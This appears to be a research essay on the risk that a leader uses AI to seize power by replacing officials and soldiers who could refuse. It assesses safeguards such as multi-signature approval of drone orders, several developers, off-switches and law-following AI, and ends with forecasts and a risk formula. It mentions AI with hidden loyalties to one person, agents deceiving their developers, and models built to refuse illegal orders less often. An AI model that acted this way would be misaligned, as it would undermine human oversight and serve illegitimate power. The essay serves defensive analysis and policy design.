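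The judge blocked the arrangement in November 2025, and the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the block on 8 September 2026 (Bramwell 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The appeals court found that the arrangement was probably illegal (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). The advocacy group Public Citizen called the ruling a major win for privacy (Public Citizen, *Court Blocks IRS from Handing Private Taxpayer Information En Masse to ICE*). But ICE had received the addresses three months before the first order. If the lawyer's refusal had held, it would have prevented the transfer.

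Automation can also leave officials in their jobs but take away their reason to use their own judgment. ICE agents use a phone app that identifies people by their faces. Representative Bennie Thompson said ICE officials had told his staff that a match counts as definitive, and that an agent may disregard a birth certificate showing American citizenship. An agent could still let the person go, but would have to overrule the app. Several senators asked ICE to stop using the app.

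Lavender is a deadlier case. The Israeli army says that analysts verify each target against international law and its own rules. Investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues describe analysts who spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male. At that speed, one analyst could approve 180 targets an hour, and with the reported error rate of 10%, about 18 of them would be wrong. The analysts could have refused, but a check that short gave them almost no information to justify it.

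None of this requires very capable AI. In Xinjiang, advanced cameras collect the data, but simple fixed rules largely determine whom to detain. A government can remove an official's judgement with a checklist, as long as somebody else acts on the result.

The only statistical evidence on whether AI replaces police officers is from China. Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Fewer patrol officers could mean fewer people who can refuse an order to break up a crowd. But the study measured hiring, not the total size of the force, and nobody has tested whether the remaining officers became more obedient.

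The evidence on the use of AI that matters most for a power grab is therefore limited to a few cases and one finding about police recruitment. None of the cases involved a machine taking over after soldiers or police had refused to use force. AI will probably replace staff in records offices well before it replaces riot police, because ordinary software can already do much of the work of handling records.

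## Safeguards designed to hold without human cooperation

If AI replaces records clerks well before it replaces riot police, governments have some time to decide which orders the later machines will be built to reject. Forethought and a group of legal scholars have made detailed proposals, but few would hold if every remaining official obeyed the leader. Most still rely on human cooperation, but from people such as the engineers who install software, the auditors who test it or the judges who interpret the law, rather than from soldiers and clerks.

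### Splitting command

A general who wants to use 1,000 soldiers has to go through their officers. Forethought suggests keeping this arrangement for autonomous weapons. Each junior officer would command a small group of them, and senior officers could reach the weapons only through the junior officers. If each junior officer commanded 100 drones, a plotter who needed 1,000 would have to win over ten officers.

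This safeguard still depends on human cooperation, because it works by keeping some people in a position to refuse. A leader could defeat it by choosing officers for their loyalty, or might need the cooperation of only the few whose drones are near the capital. The drones would also probably share software, so an engineer who could update all of them might take over the whole fleet without asking any officer.

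### A three-of-five approval rule

Forethought's alternative is to let large groups of weapons act together, but only on orders that several people have approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might have a veto. Suppose that any order to more than 500 armed drones needs digital signatures from three of five officials, and that the drones' software ignores orders without them. If each official would sign an illegal order with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance of at least three signatures is

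10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.06,

or 6%, compared with 20% if one official decides alone.

In practice each official would also think about what the others will do. Someone who refuses loses L (a job, perhaps freedom) if the order goes through anyway, and someone who signs faces a penalty K if it fails. An official who cares only about these costs, and doubts that one more signature will change the outcome, signs if

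g × L > (1 − g) × K,

where g is the probability that the order goes through. If K equals L, the official signs once g passes 50%. If the threat of prison makes K three times as large as L, g has to pass 75%. All five might therefore sign or all five refuse, depending on what they expect of each other, as with Dragu and Polborn's administrators.

The rule depends even more on who can dismiss the officials. If the president replaces three of them with loyalists who each have a 90% chance of signing, the chance of approval rises from 6% to 82%. Replacing only two raises it to 41%. Requiring four signatures would lower that to 9%, but it would also block more lawful orders. If each official is available and willing to sign a lawful order 90% of the time, a three-signature rule fails about 1% of the time and a four-signature rule about 8%, which an army under attack might not accept.

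It would help to make a new official's signature valid only after 30 days, because the president would then have to begin the purge a month before using the drones, which would give Congress and the courts time to react. Making the five independent of the president is harder. Since the Slaughter ruling, Congress probably can't protect executive officials with this power from dismissal, and if judges or lawmakers had the power to sign instead, critics would object that they were commanding the armed forces.

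The signature check is self-enforcing against a president who has only two signatures, because the drones won't move without the required signatures. But it works only as long as nobody installs software without the check, so it still depends partly on engineers' cooperation.

### Several developers and an off-switch

If the military bought weapons from several companies, a company that had secretly trained its weapons to obey its chief executive would control only part of the force. Forethought adds that separate manufacturers aren't enough, because if they all used one developer's AI to design and pilot their weapons, that developer could still subvert all of them. The AI therefore also has to come from several developers. As a backup, each weapon should have a remote off-switch that people control and that works even if the AI doesn't behave as its developers intended.

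Buying weapons from several suppliers makes a hidden loyalty in one supplier's weapons less useful, even if nobody refuses an order, so this proposal is partly self-enforcing. Auditors would still have to confirm that the suppliers were independent, and somebody would have to order the unaffected weapons to resist. The off-switch depends on whoever holds it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that autonomous military systems may act where communications are cut, or faster than a commander can intervene. In either case, an off-switch might not work in time, and a rule requiring signatures could have the same problem.

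Buying from several developers offers little protection against a president who openly demands obedience from all of them. It can even help him do without a developer that refuses, as the Anthropic dispute showed.

### Human soldiers for domestic force

Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. The weapons could fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers would be allowed to deal with a domestic insurrection.

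A software lock could enforce the ban without human cooperation, but the ban is meant to preserve soldiers' ability to refuse orders, a safeguard that does depend on cooperation. That ability would help against an order to attack a peaceful crowd, but not against milder deployments like the one in Los Angeles.

A leader might get around the ban by calling protesters foreign agents. Unarmed robots could also surround a parliament, and a rule for the armed forces would not cover police robots. The army would have to keep enough trained people for emergencies at home, even if machines were cheaper.

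### Equally capable AI for legislatures and courts

A president with far better AI than Congress has could find legal loopholes that lawmakers didn't know existed. Forethought therefore recommends sharing AI that is good at strategy as widely as possible. Where that would be too dangerous, it recommends giving trusted outsiders, including legislators from several parties, the same access as the head of state. It would not share weapons-design capabilities this way, but would have several government bodies oversee their use.

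Lawmakers with access to the same AI model as the executive could use it to check spending records, test the army's AI systems for hidden loyalties and prepare a court case within hours. They would still need people to act on what they found. A legislature whose majority supports the leader might do nothing, however good its AI was. Access to the model may also be of little use if the executive has a thousand times more computing capacity to run it. If the model itself had a hidden loyalty, it could mislead every branch of government at once.

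This proposal is the least self-enforcing, because it only gives better information to people who must then persuade others. It could still matter a lot early on, when legislators are deciding which of the other safeguards to require.

### AI trained to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A henchman would obey the law mainly to keep its boss out of trouble, so it would have little reason to obey it if the boss had legal immunity. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal order even if nobody could be punished for carrying it out.

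O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but if an AI warden did the same in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI from such jobs unless it passed a test of how reliably it follows the law. They also suggest that Congress could require government AI agents to run only on chips that reject uncertified AI. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress that agencies should verify that an agent obeys the law even when someone instructs it not to.

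If the training worked, this would be the most self-enforcing of the six proposals, because the force itself would refuse. Until then, it relies on the engineers who train the AI, the evaluators who test it and whoever guards it against retraining. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail in leading models, and that AI agents may deceive their developers.

Developers would also have to decide who settles what the law means. Forethought considers three answers and finds a danger in each:

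- **The intentions of whoever wrote the rules.** The writers might have intentions that nobody else can see in the text.
- **The rulings of a court or committee.** If every machine obeyed it without question, the committee could seize power itself.
- **The AI's own reading.** It might act on a loophole that no one had anticipated.

Forethought's main advice is to test the AI on as many difficult cases as possible, including absurd ones, before anyone deploys it.

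A law-following army would also be little protection against a leader who changes the law. It would have accepted nearly everything Viktor Orbán did in Hungary, although it should also have accepted his defeat. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI to behave, tries to address this problem. It describes Claude as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed, and asks it to refuse to help with them even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is meant to support checks and balances even when the law doesn't require them.

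A drawback of safeguards that go beyond what the law requires is that the company decides which uses of power are legitimate. The absolute ban in Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers only flagrant attempts to seize extreme power, and the document leaves other cases to Claude's judgement. Lawfare objects to the name "constitution" because a political constitution limits the ruler, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. Anthropic can rewrite the document, so outsiders need some way to check what the company trains its models to do.

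### What governments and companies had adopted by late 2026

None of the six proposals was in force in full in the United States by early December 2026. The table gives the nearest equivalents.

| Proposal | Nearest equivalent in force | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Split command | The ordinary chain of human officers | A limit on how many autonomous weapons one person may control |
| Several approvals | Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and use | A rule for large individual orders |
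| Several developers | The Pentagon buys AI models from several companies | A requirement that no single developer's AI could subvert the whole force |
| Human soldiers for domestic force | Limits on police work by federal troops | A ban on autonomous weapons at home |
| AI for Congress and the courts | Commercial models that anyone can buy | A right to the same models and computing capacity as the executive |
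| Law-following AI | Some company policies, such as Anthropic's | A legal duty, and an accepted test |

The Pentagon has gone furthest in using several developers. In July 2025 it signed agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, later called its reliance on a single model a mistake. His reason was performance, because the best model changes so often. Using several developers might also make a hidden loyalty in one model less dangerous, but nobody designed the policy for that purpose.

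The Pentagon has moved in the opposite direction from O'Keefe and colleagues by seeking a model that refuses less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites documents, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit, showing that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the clause and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer first told Biddle that the signed version included the clause, then withdrew the statement. An army has good reason to want fewer refusals, since commercial models can refuse ordinary military work. But unless the developer trains the model to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones, a model that refuses less would also obey more illegal orders.

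Congress had considered rules on military AI but not enacted them by early December. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Center for American Progress has urged Congress to include strong protections in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Human authority over weapons would help prevent accidents and unlawful killing in war, but it would do less to prevent a coup, because the human in authority could be the one seizing power.

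Law-following AI is still mostly a research programme. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it only a "plausibly desirable" form of AI.

### Could a leader repeal the safeguards first?

A leader strong enough to seize power may be strong enough to remove these safeguards first. He could order engineers to delete the signature check, replace a developer whose AI refuses too much, or persuade a friendly legislature to repeal the law. Forethought acknowledges this risk but thinks the safeguards would still help substantially.

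A persuasive reason for such safeguards is that many would-be usurpers are probably opportunists. A president might never plan a coup but be tempted if he lost an election while commanding an army that obeyed only him. If the army needed three other people's signatures before it could act, he would have to start dismantling that rule long before he knew he would need to. Such safeguards would do much less against a patient leader who had planned a takeover for years.

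Forethought also argues that some protections are hard for any one actor to remove. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone, and other powerful people may resist losing their share of control. The Anthropic dispute partly tests this argument. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on 6 March 2026 the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Vincent reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September. Removing one company's limits therefore took more than six months. The administration also had to defend itself in two courts, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the official record behind its actions "slim".

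So removal was visible and had serious drawbacks, but it largely worked. If the law required every supplier to build in a signature check, the check would be harder to remove, since changing suppliers would not avoid it. A safeguard that places little burden on the army is also more likely to last than one that slows it down, because a leader can't so easily present its removal as a military necessity.

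Leaders may support limits on themselves while nobody knows who will control the most powerful AI. Each American party expects to be out of the White House at some point, and has reason to fear what the other could do with an obedient army. This motive weakens once one side believes it will stay in power.

Seeing that a safeguard is being removed helps only if somebody can respond. Today, if a president ordered engineers to remove a signature check, they could refuse or tell Congress, a court could block the order, and officers would know what he was preparing. If he waited until AI had replaced most of the engineers and soldiers, people might learn of the removal but be unable to stop it. Institutions therefore have the best chance of establishing these safeguards while leaders still depend on human cooperation. If strong institutions do so now, the country could be more resilient later.

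Excellent courts and a law-abiding army would help a country little if its legislature never made rules for military AI. A country with weaker institutions might do better if it passed one good law in time. In the United States, the incoming majority in Congress could refuse to fund autonomous weapons that lack a signature check, as long as the military still needs money from Congress to buy them.

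## Forecasts and surveys that put numbers on the risk

Political scientists have estimated how likely American democracy is to fail, and AI experts have estimated how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. The two groups have mostly answered separate surveys, so there are very few published estimates of the risk that a leader uses AI to escape the limits on their power.

### What political scientists expect by 2032

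Since 2017, Bright Line Watch has asked political scientists at American universities to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports an average rating of 60 from the 568 experts who answered in July 2026, up from a record low of 53 in April 2025 but below the 67 of November 2024. Experts recently gave Mexico 60, Britain 83 and Canada 88.

These ratings change with news that has little to do with elections or courts. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) describes a survey that was under way when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The average rating started at 60 and fell after the capture.

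In July the experts also chose among four descriptions of the American political system, then estimated how likely each was to fit best in 2032.

| Description | Experts who chose it for 2026 | Mean probability for 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on those in power | 3% | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 55% | 41% |
| Unfair, tilted elections, weak checks | 41% | 27% |
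| Those in power can't be voted out and face no real checks | 1% | 8% |

The last description is close to breakdown. Treisman's estimate of 1 in 3,000 a year comes to about 0.2% over six years, so the experts' 8% is about 40 times as high.

Part of the gap may come from averaging. If 85% of the experts answered 2% and the other 15% answered 42%, the mean would be 8% even though most of them thought the outcome very unlikely. The experts also knew what the government had done since 2025, which Treisman's model leaves out.

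On average, the experts predict a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. These numbers would be closer together if the experts thought courts and Congress could restrain any president.

### The experts' record of pessimism

Bright Line Watch's experts have often expected worse outcomes than those that occurred. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked their forecasts of 69 events that would have been bad for democracy. The average forecast was about 45%, but only 22% of the events occurred. In October 2024, the average forecast was 44%, but only 11% of the events occurred.

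Little's correction starts with the median forecast for each event, which a few extreme answers can't move much. He fits a smooth curve relating past medians to how often such events occurred, and uses it to find a corrected probability. A 50% forecast that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian (the official who interprets its rules) by June 2025 becomes 14%. A 70% forecast that Trump would create a board to review generals becomes 41%. Forecasts close to certainty hardly change, because 13 of the 16 events with medians above 75% occurred.

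Taking medians and correcting them halves the average squared error, from 0.20 for individual experts' raw forecasts to 0.10. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The experts who rated American democracy lowest scored only slightly better than that, and specialists in American politics were the most accurate. These results give some support to the worry that pessimism also affects democracy ratings, although Little says he can't tell whether experts have become more pessimistic over time.

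Bright Line Watch did not correct the 8% for 2032 for experts' past overestimates. Individual forecasts below 10% averaged 5%, but about 3% of those events occurred. Events that experts put at 40–50% happened less than a quarter of the time. Cutting the 8% by similar proportions would leave about 4% or 5%, still more than 20 times Treisman's figure. This is a rough guess, because the past forecasts were about specific events, such as whether prosecutors would indict Hunter Biden by the end of 2023, and can't show how well the same people predict a change in the whole political system.

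### The Metaculus threat index

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events without betting money. In December 2025, Metaculus and Bright Line Watch launched the U.S. Democracy Threat Index, a set of questions about events that would harm democracy, each asked separately for 2025–2026 and 2027–2028. Anyone can take part, and the most accurate forecasters share $10,000.

By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events tracked for 2025–2026 had occurred. They included mass pardons of the president's associates, a court holding part of the executive branch in contempt, and Justice Department leaders overriding normal procedures to pursue the president's critics. None of the 11 was an attempt by the government to use force against Congress or the courts. The count is therefore evidence of backsliding, but it does not imply a 30% chance that democracy ends.

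Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* reports that the index level forecasters expected for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then fell to 39%. It praises the method but warns that whoever picks the questions can bias the result. For example, one question asks about payments to a cryptocurrency linked to the president, a form of corruption so far associated with Republicans. The same problem affects comparisons with earlier years, because people writing the questions in 2025 naturally had that year's threats in mind.

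Bright Line Watch compared its experts' corrected forecasts with those of Metaculus users and three AI forecasting systems for six of the events. It also asked the experts how likely each attempt was to succeed.

| Event | Chance of an attempt (range of forecasts) | Chance of success if attempted (experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department announces a case against a leading opponent, 2027–2028 | 46–61% | 79% for charges, 7% for a conviction |
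| President or another official tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order, 2027–2028 | 11–45% | 43% |
| Espionage Act charges against a journalist, 2027–2028 | 13–30% | 54% |
| President suspends habeas corpus (the right to challenge detention in court), 2027–2028 | 4–11% | 60% |
| Losing candidates for governor or senator refuse to concede, 2026 | 14–42% | 27% |
| Officials block a party's nominee for statewide office, 2026 | 2–5% | 74% |

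In the first row, the experts seem very confident in judges and juries. They think prosecutors would probably charge an opponent of the president but would very rarely win a conviction by 2030. They are less confident about court orders. If there is a 45% chance that a president tries to ignore a court, as Metaculus users think, and 43% of attempts succeed, the chance that a president gets away with it is about 19%. With the lowest forecast of an attempt, 11%, the chance is about 5%. Both results assume that the president has to persuade human law enforcement officers.

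*Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US*, an October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected several forecasts that directly address the end of democracy. Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030, but only a 3% chance that Trump would hold power beyond 2028. These forecasts are consistent only if forecasters expected democracy to fail mostly in ways that did not involve Trump staying in power, or if the criteria for "not a democracy" were easy to meet.

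A former top trader on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, replied that the Manifold prices in the post were badly biased. Real-money markets have a related problem, which is that they can overprice unlikely events that are years away. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening by 2029 but trades at 5%. Someone who bets against it has to tie up 95 cents for about four years to earn 5 cents, or about 1.3% a year. A savings account may pay more, so traders have little reason to correct the price. Metaculus doesn't have this problem because its forecasters don't stake money.

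### The November elections as a test

Bright Line Watch's latest published ratings date from July, so they don't reflect the midterms, though some of its forecasts were about those elections. In October, Votebeat, a news site about elections, surveyed 31 election experts for their own midterm forecasts. *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere* (Rakich, 2026) reports that they thought federal agents might disrupt voting but doubted that anyone would overturn a result.

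The outcome was closer to the optimists' forecasts. The political scientist Frances Lee had predicted a normal midterm, and said in an interview afterwards that she thought she had been too cautious. *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026) reports that turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, and that Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. Losing candidates had conceded by 9 November, although a few very close races were undecided. The experts' corrected forecasts had put the chance that two or more losers of competitive races would refuse to concede at 14%, Metaculus users had put it at 17%, and the AI systems had put it at 26–42%. A single election can't show which group forecasts better, but the result fits Little's finding that raw forecasts of bad events tend to be too high.

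Brechenmacher (2026), in *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health*, agrees that elections still work as a check but argues that voters mainly punished high prices, corruption and the Iran war, and might not do so next time. She also credits the decentralised election system with limiting federal interference. That system depends on the cooperation of thousands of local officials, so the midterms are good evidence of how it works while the government still needs people to cooperate, but much weaker evidence of how it would work under a president with an obedient automated force.

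### What AI experts expect if progress is rapid

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public. The ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes a rare question about both AI and democracy. The question was how many of the world's ten largest economies the EIU would class as authoritarian in its Democracy Index by 2040. China and Russia are classed as authoritarian today. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada.

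Without any assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number to stay about the same. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which is close to what Forethought assumes in its account of AI-enabled coups. If that happens, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three do.

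It is tempting to conclude that rapid progress raises the risk from nearly nothing to 25%, but the two forecasts measure different things. "About the same" is a middle estimate of the number of authoritarian countries, and 25% is the chance of a bad outcome. An expert could expect no change in the typical case and still see a substantial chance that two democracies fall. The overall chance of that is

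r × 0.25 + (1 − r) × s,

where r is the probability of rapid progress and s is the chance that two fall without it. If r were 30% and s were 3% (both invented), the total would be about 10%, yet the most likely number of new authoritarian countries could still be zero.

The 25% forecast also isn't broken down by country. If all eight countries had equal and independent risks, it would imply about a 12% chance of each becoming authoritarian by 2040 and about a 6% chance of three or more doing so, close to the panel's 5%. Treisman's annual estimate implies about a 0.5% chance for the United States over the same period. Equal risks are unrealistic, however, and the panel's forecast is also consistent with a much higher risk for India and the United States and a much lower one for Germany and Canada.

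### How far the United States would have to fall

The United States would have to fall a long way for the EIU to class it as authoritarian. It scored 7.65 for 2025 and would have to lose more than 3.65 points. The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* lists the EIU's categories as full democracy (above 8), flawed democracy (6 to 8), hybrid regime (4 to 6) and authoritarian regime (below 4).

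The United States scored 8.22 on the EIU's democracy index in 2006, according to Pew Research Center's *Democracy indicators show a decline in America’s standing in recent years*, and had fallen 0.57 points to 7.65 by 2025. The EIU called the country a "glaring exception" to a stable year because it lost 0.2 points in 2025. If it lost 0.2 points every year until 2040, it would score 4.65 and still be a hybrid regime. To fall to 4.0, the threshold for an authoritarian regime, by 2040, it would have to lose about 0.24 points a year.

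EIU's method also makes a sudden fall in the score difficult, because the score is the average of five category scores. If the American scores for elections and for the functioning of government both dropped to zero and the other three stayed the same, the total would still be at least 4.5. An executive coup would probably damage civil liberties as well, which could bring the score below 4. But a president could stop holding meaningful elections and the country might still count as a hybrid regime for a while. In 2024, EIU classed Turkey as a hybrid regime and Hungary as a flawed democracy, while V-Dem counted both as autocracies.

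Seven countries changed category in 2025, and Angola became authoritarian, according to Democracy Without Borders. But five of the seven moved towards democracy, and Angola started much closer to the threshold of 4 than any of the eight large democracies.

Earlier forecasts for the United States were well above the authoritarian range. In January 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the Democracy Index of the United States in 2040?* had a median of 7.3, with the middle half of the forecast between 6.55 and 7.86. A companion question, Metaculus' *Will the United States drop below a 7 in the Democracy index*, stood at 30%. Only 51 people had answered the first question and 33 the second, all before most of what happened in Trump's second term. Even so, the contrast suggests that the panel's experts think rapid AI progress could lead to outcomes outside the range ordinary political forecasts consider.

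### Probabilities from AI-risk researchers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* is the best-known study of the subject, but it gives no probability of such a coup. It discusses institutions, but not in enough detail to show whether a country with excellent courts faces half the risk of a country with poor ones or nearly the same risk.

Other researchers have estimated the chances of broader outcomes. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of AI systems taking over at 22%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The other 24 points cover all other causes of such damage, including a power grab by people, and he didn't break them down further. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging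 in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He thought the main protection was the number of independent countries, because people could compare them and flee from one to another.

Surveys of AI researchers tend to ask how worried they are about a risk instead of how likely they think it is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Of those asked about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Many researchers take the danger seriously, but someone could be extremely concerned whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

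The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability of catastrophe, which it defined by the number of deaths, so a permanent coup that killed no one would not count. The median expert put the chance that AI causes more than a tenth of the world's people to die within a five-year period by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow.

*AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, gives 27 countries scores, not probabilities, for how well placed they are to withstand AI's harmful effects on democracy. Denmark came first with 86.2 and China last with 28.6, and the top ten were all liberal democracies. However, 88 of the 117 indicators measured the general health of democracy, so countries with good institutions scored high partly because of how the scores were built. The ranking therefore doesn't show that strong institutions protect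 against AI.

The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. New Zealand is tenth if strengths can fully make up for weaknesses and 19th if they can't. More importantly for power grabs, the pilot leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this omission and plan to consider such use in a fuller version.

### Two kinds of expert, two kinds of question

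The table compares what forecasters were asked.

| Forecast | Outcome | Probability | AI in the question? | Courts or soldiers in the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright Line Watch, July 2026 | US leaders can't be voted out and face no real checks in 2032 | 8% (uncorrected mean) | No | Checks in general |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | The US is not a democracy by 2030 | 25% | No | No |
| Metaculus, August 2026 | An official tells law enforcement to ignore a court order in 2027–2028 | 45% | No | Courts and police |
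| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least two of eight large democracies become authoritarian by 2040 | About 25% | Yes, rapid progress assumed | No |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI systems take over | 22% | Yes | No |
| Caplan, 2008 | Lasting totalitarian world government | 5% | No | No |

The political scientists' questions mostly left out the military. In July, Bright Line Watch asked its experts whether Congress and the courts could limit the president, but it asked only the public about the military's political neutrality. The threat index includes two principles about the military. Metaculus resolved one of the index's questions, about deploying troops in three or more large metropolitan areas, by mistake, then cancelled it and started again. Bright Line Watch lists the index's principles and many of its questions, and none of them mentions AI.

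The political scientists may have considered AI when they thought about 2032, but nothing prompted them to. On the AI experts' panel, those who expected more authoritarian countries mostly wrote about surveillance, censorship and repression. In all three, AI helps a government's existing staff, so even the 25% figure may not fully reflect the risk from a leader who no longer needs that staff. The figure may equally be too high, because AI experts have no special knowledge of how democracies survive, and Little found that people outside the relevant subfield were the most pessimistic and the least accurate.

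A better survey would ask both groups about the same countries under slow and rapid progress. To use invented numbers, forecasters might give India a 10% chance of becoming authoritarian under slow progress and Germany 0.5%, a ratio of 20 to 1. Answers of 30% and 1.5% under rapid progress would imply that strong institutions protect a country as well as before, while answers of 30% and 15% would imply that most of the protection disappears. These forecasts would still be opinions about something nobody has seen, but they would put a number on how much forecasters expect strong institutions to protect a country once AI can replace officials and soldiers.

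## Combining the evidence in one estimate

The simplest way to combine the evidence is to estimate the chance of success separately for a leader who still needs people's cooperation and for one who doesn't, then weight the results by how likely each case is. Let a, the automation chance, be the probability that AI has already replaced the people an attempt would need by the time somebody makes one. Let s0 be the chance of success if the attempt still needs those people, and s1 the chance if it doesn't. Then

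P(success | attempt) = a × s1 + (1 − a) × s0.

Historical statistics, democracy ratings and surveys of soldiers are mostly evidence about s0. An example with invented figures illustrates how much that evidence matters. In this example, s0 is 2% in a strong democracy and 20% in a weak one, while s1 is 60% in both because neither country has prepared for machines that obey whoever commands them. In the last column, the same strong democracy has cut its s1 to 20% with safeguards, such as requiring several officials to sign large orders.

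| Automation chance (a) | Strong democracy | Weak democracy | Strong democracy with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 24% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 31% | 40% | 11% |
| 90% | 54.2% | 56% | 18.2% |

If the chance of automation is 10%, an attempt is three times as likely to succeed in the weak democracy as in the strong one without safeguards. At 90%, the two risks are almost equal. With safeguards, the strong democracy's risk at 90% falls to 18.2%, and the weak democracy's risk is again three times as high. How much weight present institutions deserve therefore depends on how likely automation is and on whether those institutions use their influence to lower s1.

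The strong democracy is ten times safer when the chance of automation is zero, but only twice as safe when that chance reaches 21%. Even at 10%, the automated case accounts for 6 of its 7.8 percentage points of risk. Better evidence about its soldiers and courts would therefore change the estimate less than better evidence about the automated case. Halving s0 would lower the 7.8% to 6.9%, while halving s1 would lower it to 4.8%.

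A weak democracy that adopted the same safeguards would face a 20% chance of success, whatever its chance of automation. The strong democracy without safeguards would face a higher chance of success once its chance of automation passed 31%.

The formula treats automation as all or nothing. If AI replaced only seven of the ten people an order has to pass through, the chance of success would lie between s0 and s1.

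### Adding the chance of an attempt

Institutions also affect whether anyone tries to seize power, and a change that makes attempts rarer can make them more likely to succeed. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* gives the example of spending more on an army, which should make officers less willing to attempt a coup but more capable of carrying one out. Automation could similarly leave generals with too few soldiers for a coup of their own while giving the president a force that obeys without question.

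*Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2024) reports that 77% of "autocoups" succeed, meaning attempts by leaders to extend their own terms by breaking or getting around the constitution. Success rates like this are a poor source for s0 because people who try to seize power choose their moment, as *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues for ordinary coups. For the same reason, 2% may be too low for the strong democracy. It would suit an attempt at a random moment, but most real attempts would come when the odds looked unusually good.

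Selection raises the automation chance too, because opportunists are more likely to act once they have an obedient force. Let b be the chance that AI replaces the necessary people during some decade, whether or not anyone attempts to seize power. Let t0 be the chance of an attempt in that decade if it hasn't replaced them, and t1 the chance if it has. Then

a = b × t1 / [b × t1 + (1 − b) × t0].

Suppose b is 10% in the strong democracy, and automation raises the chance of an attempt from 1% to 5%. The automation chance given an attempt is then 36%, not 10%, and the total risk of a successful seizure is about 0.32%, compared with about 0.08% if automation had no effect on attempts. A forecaster who sets the automation chance equal to the share of the state that AI is likely to run will therefore usually underestimate the risk.

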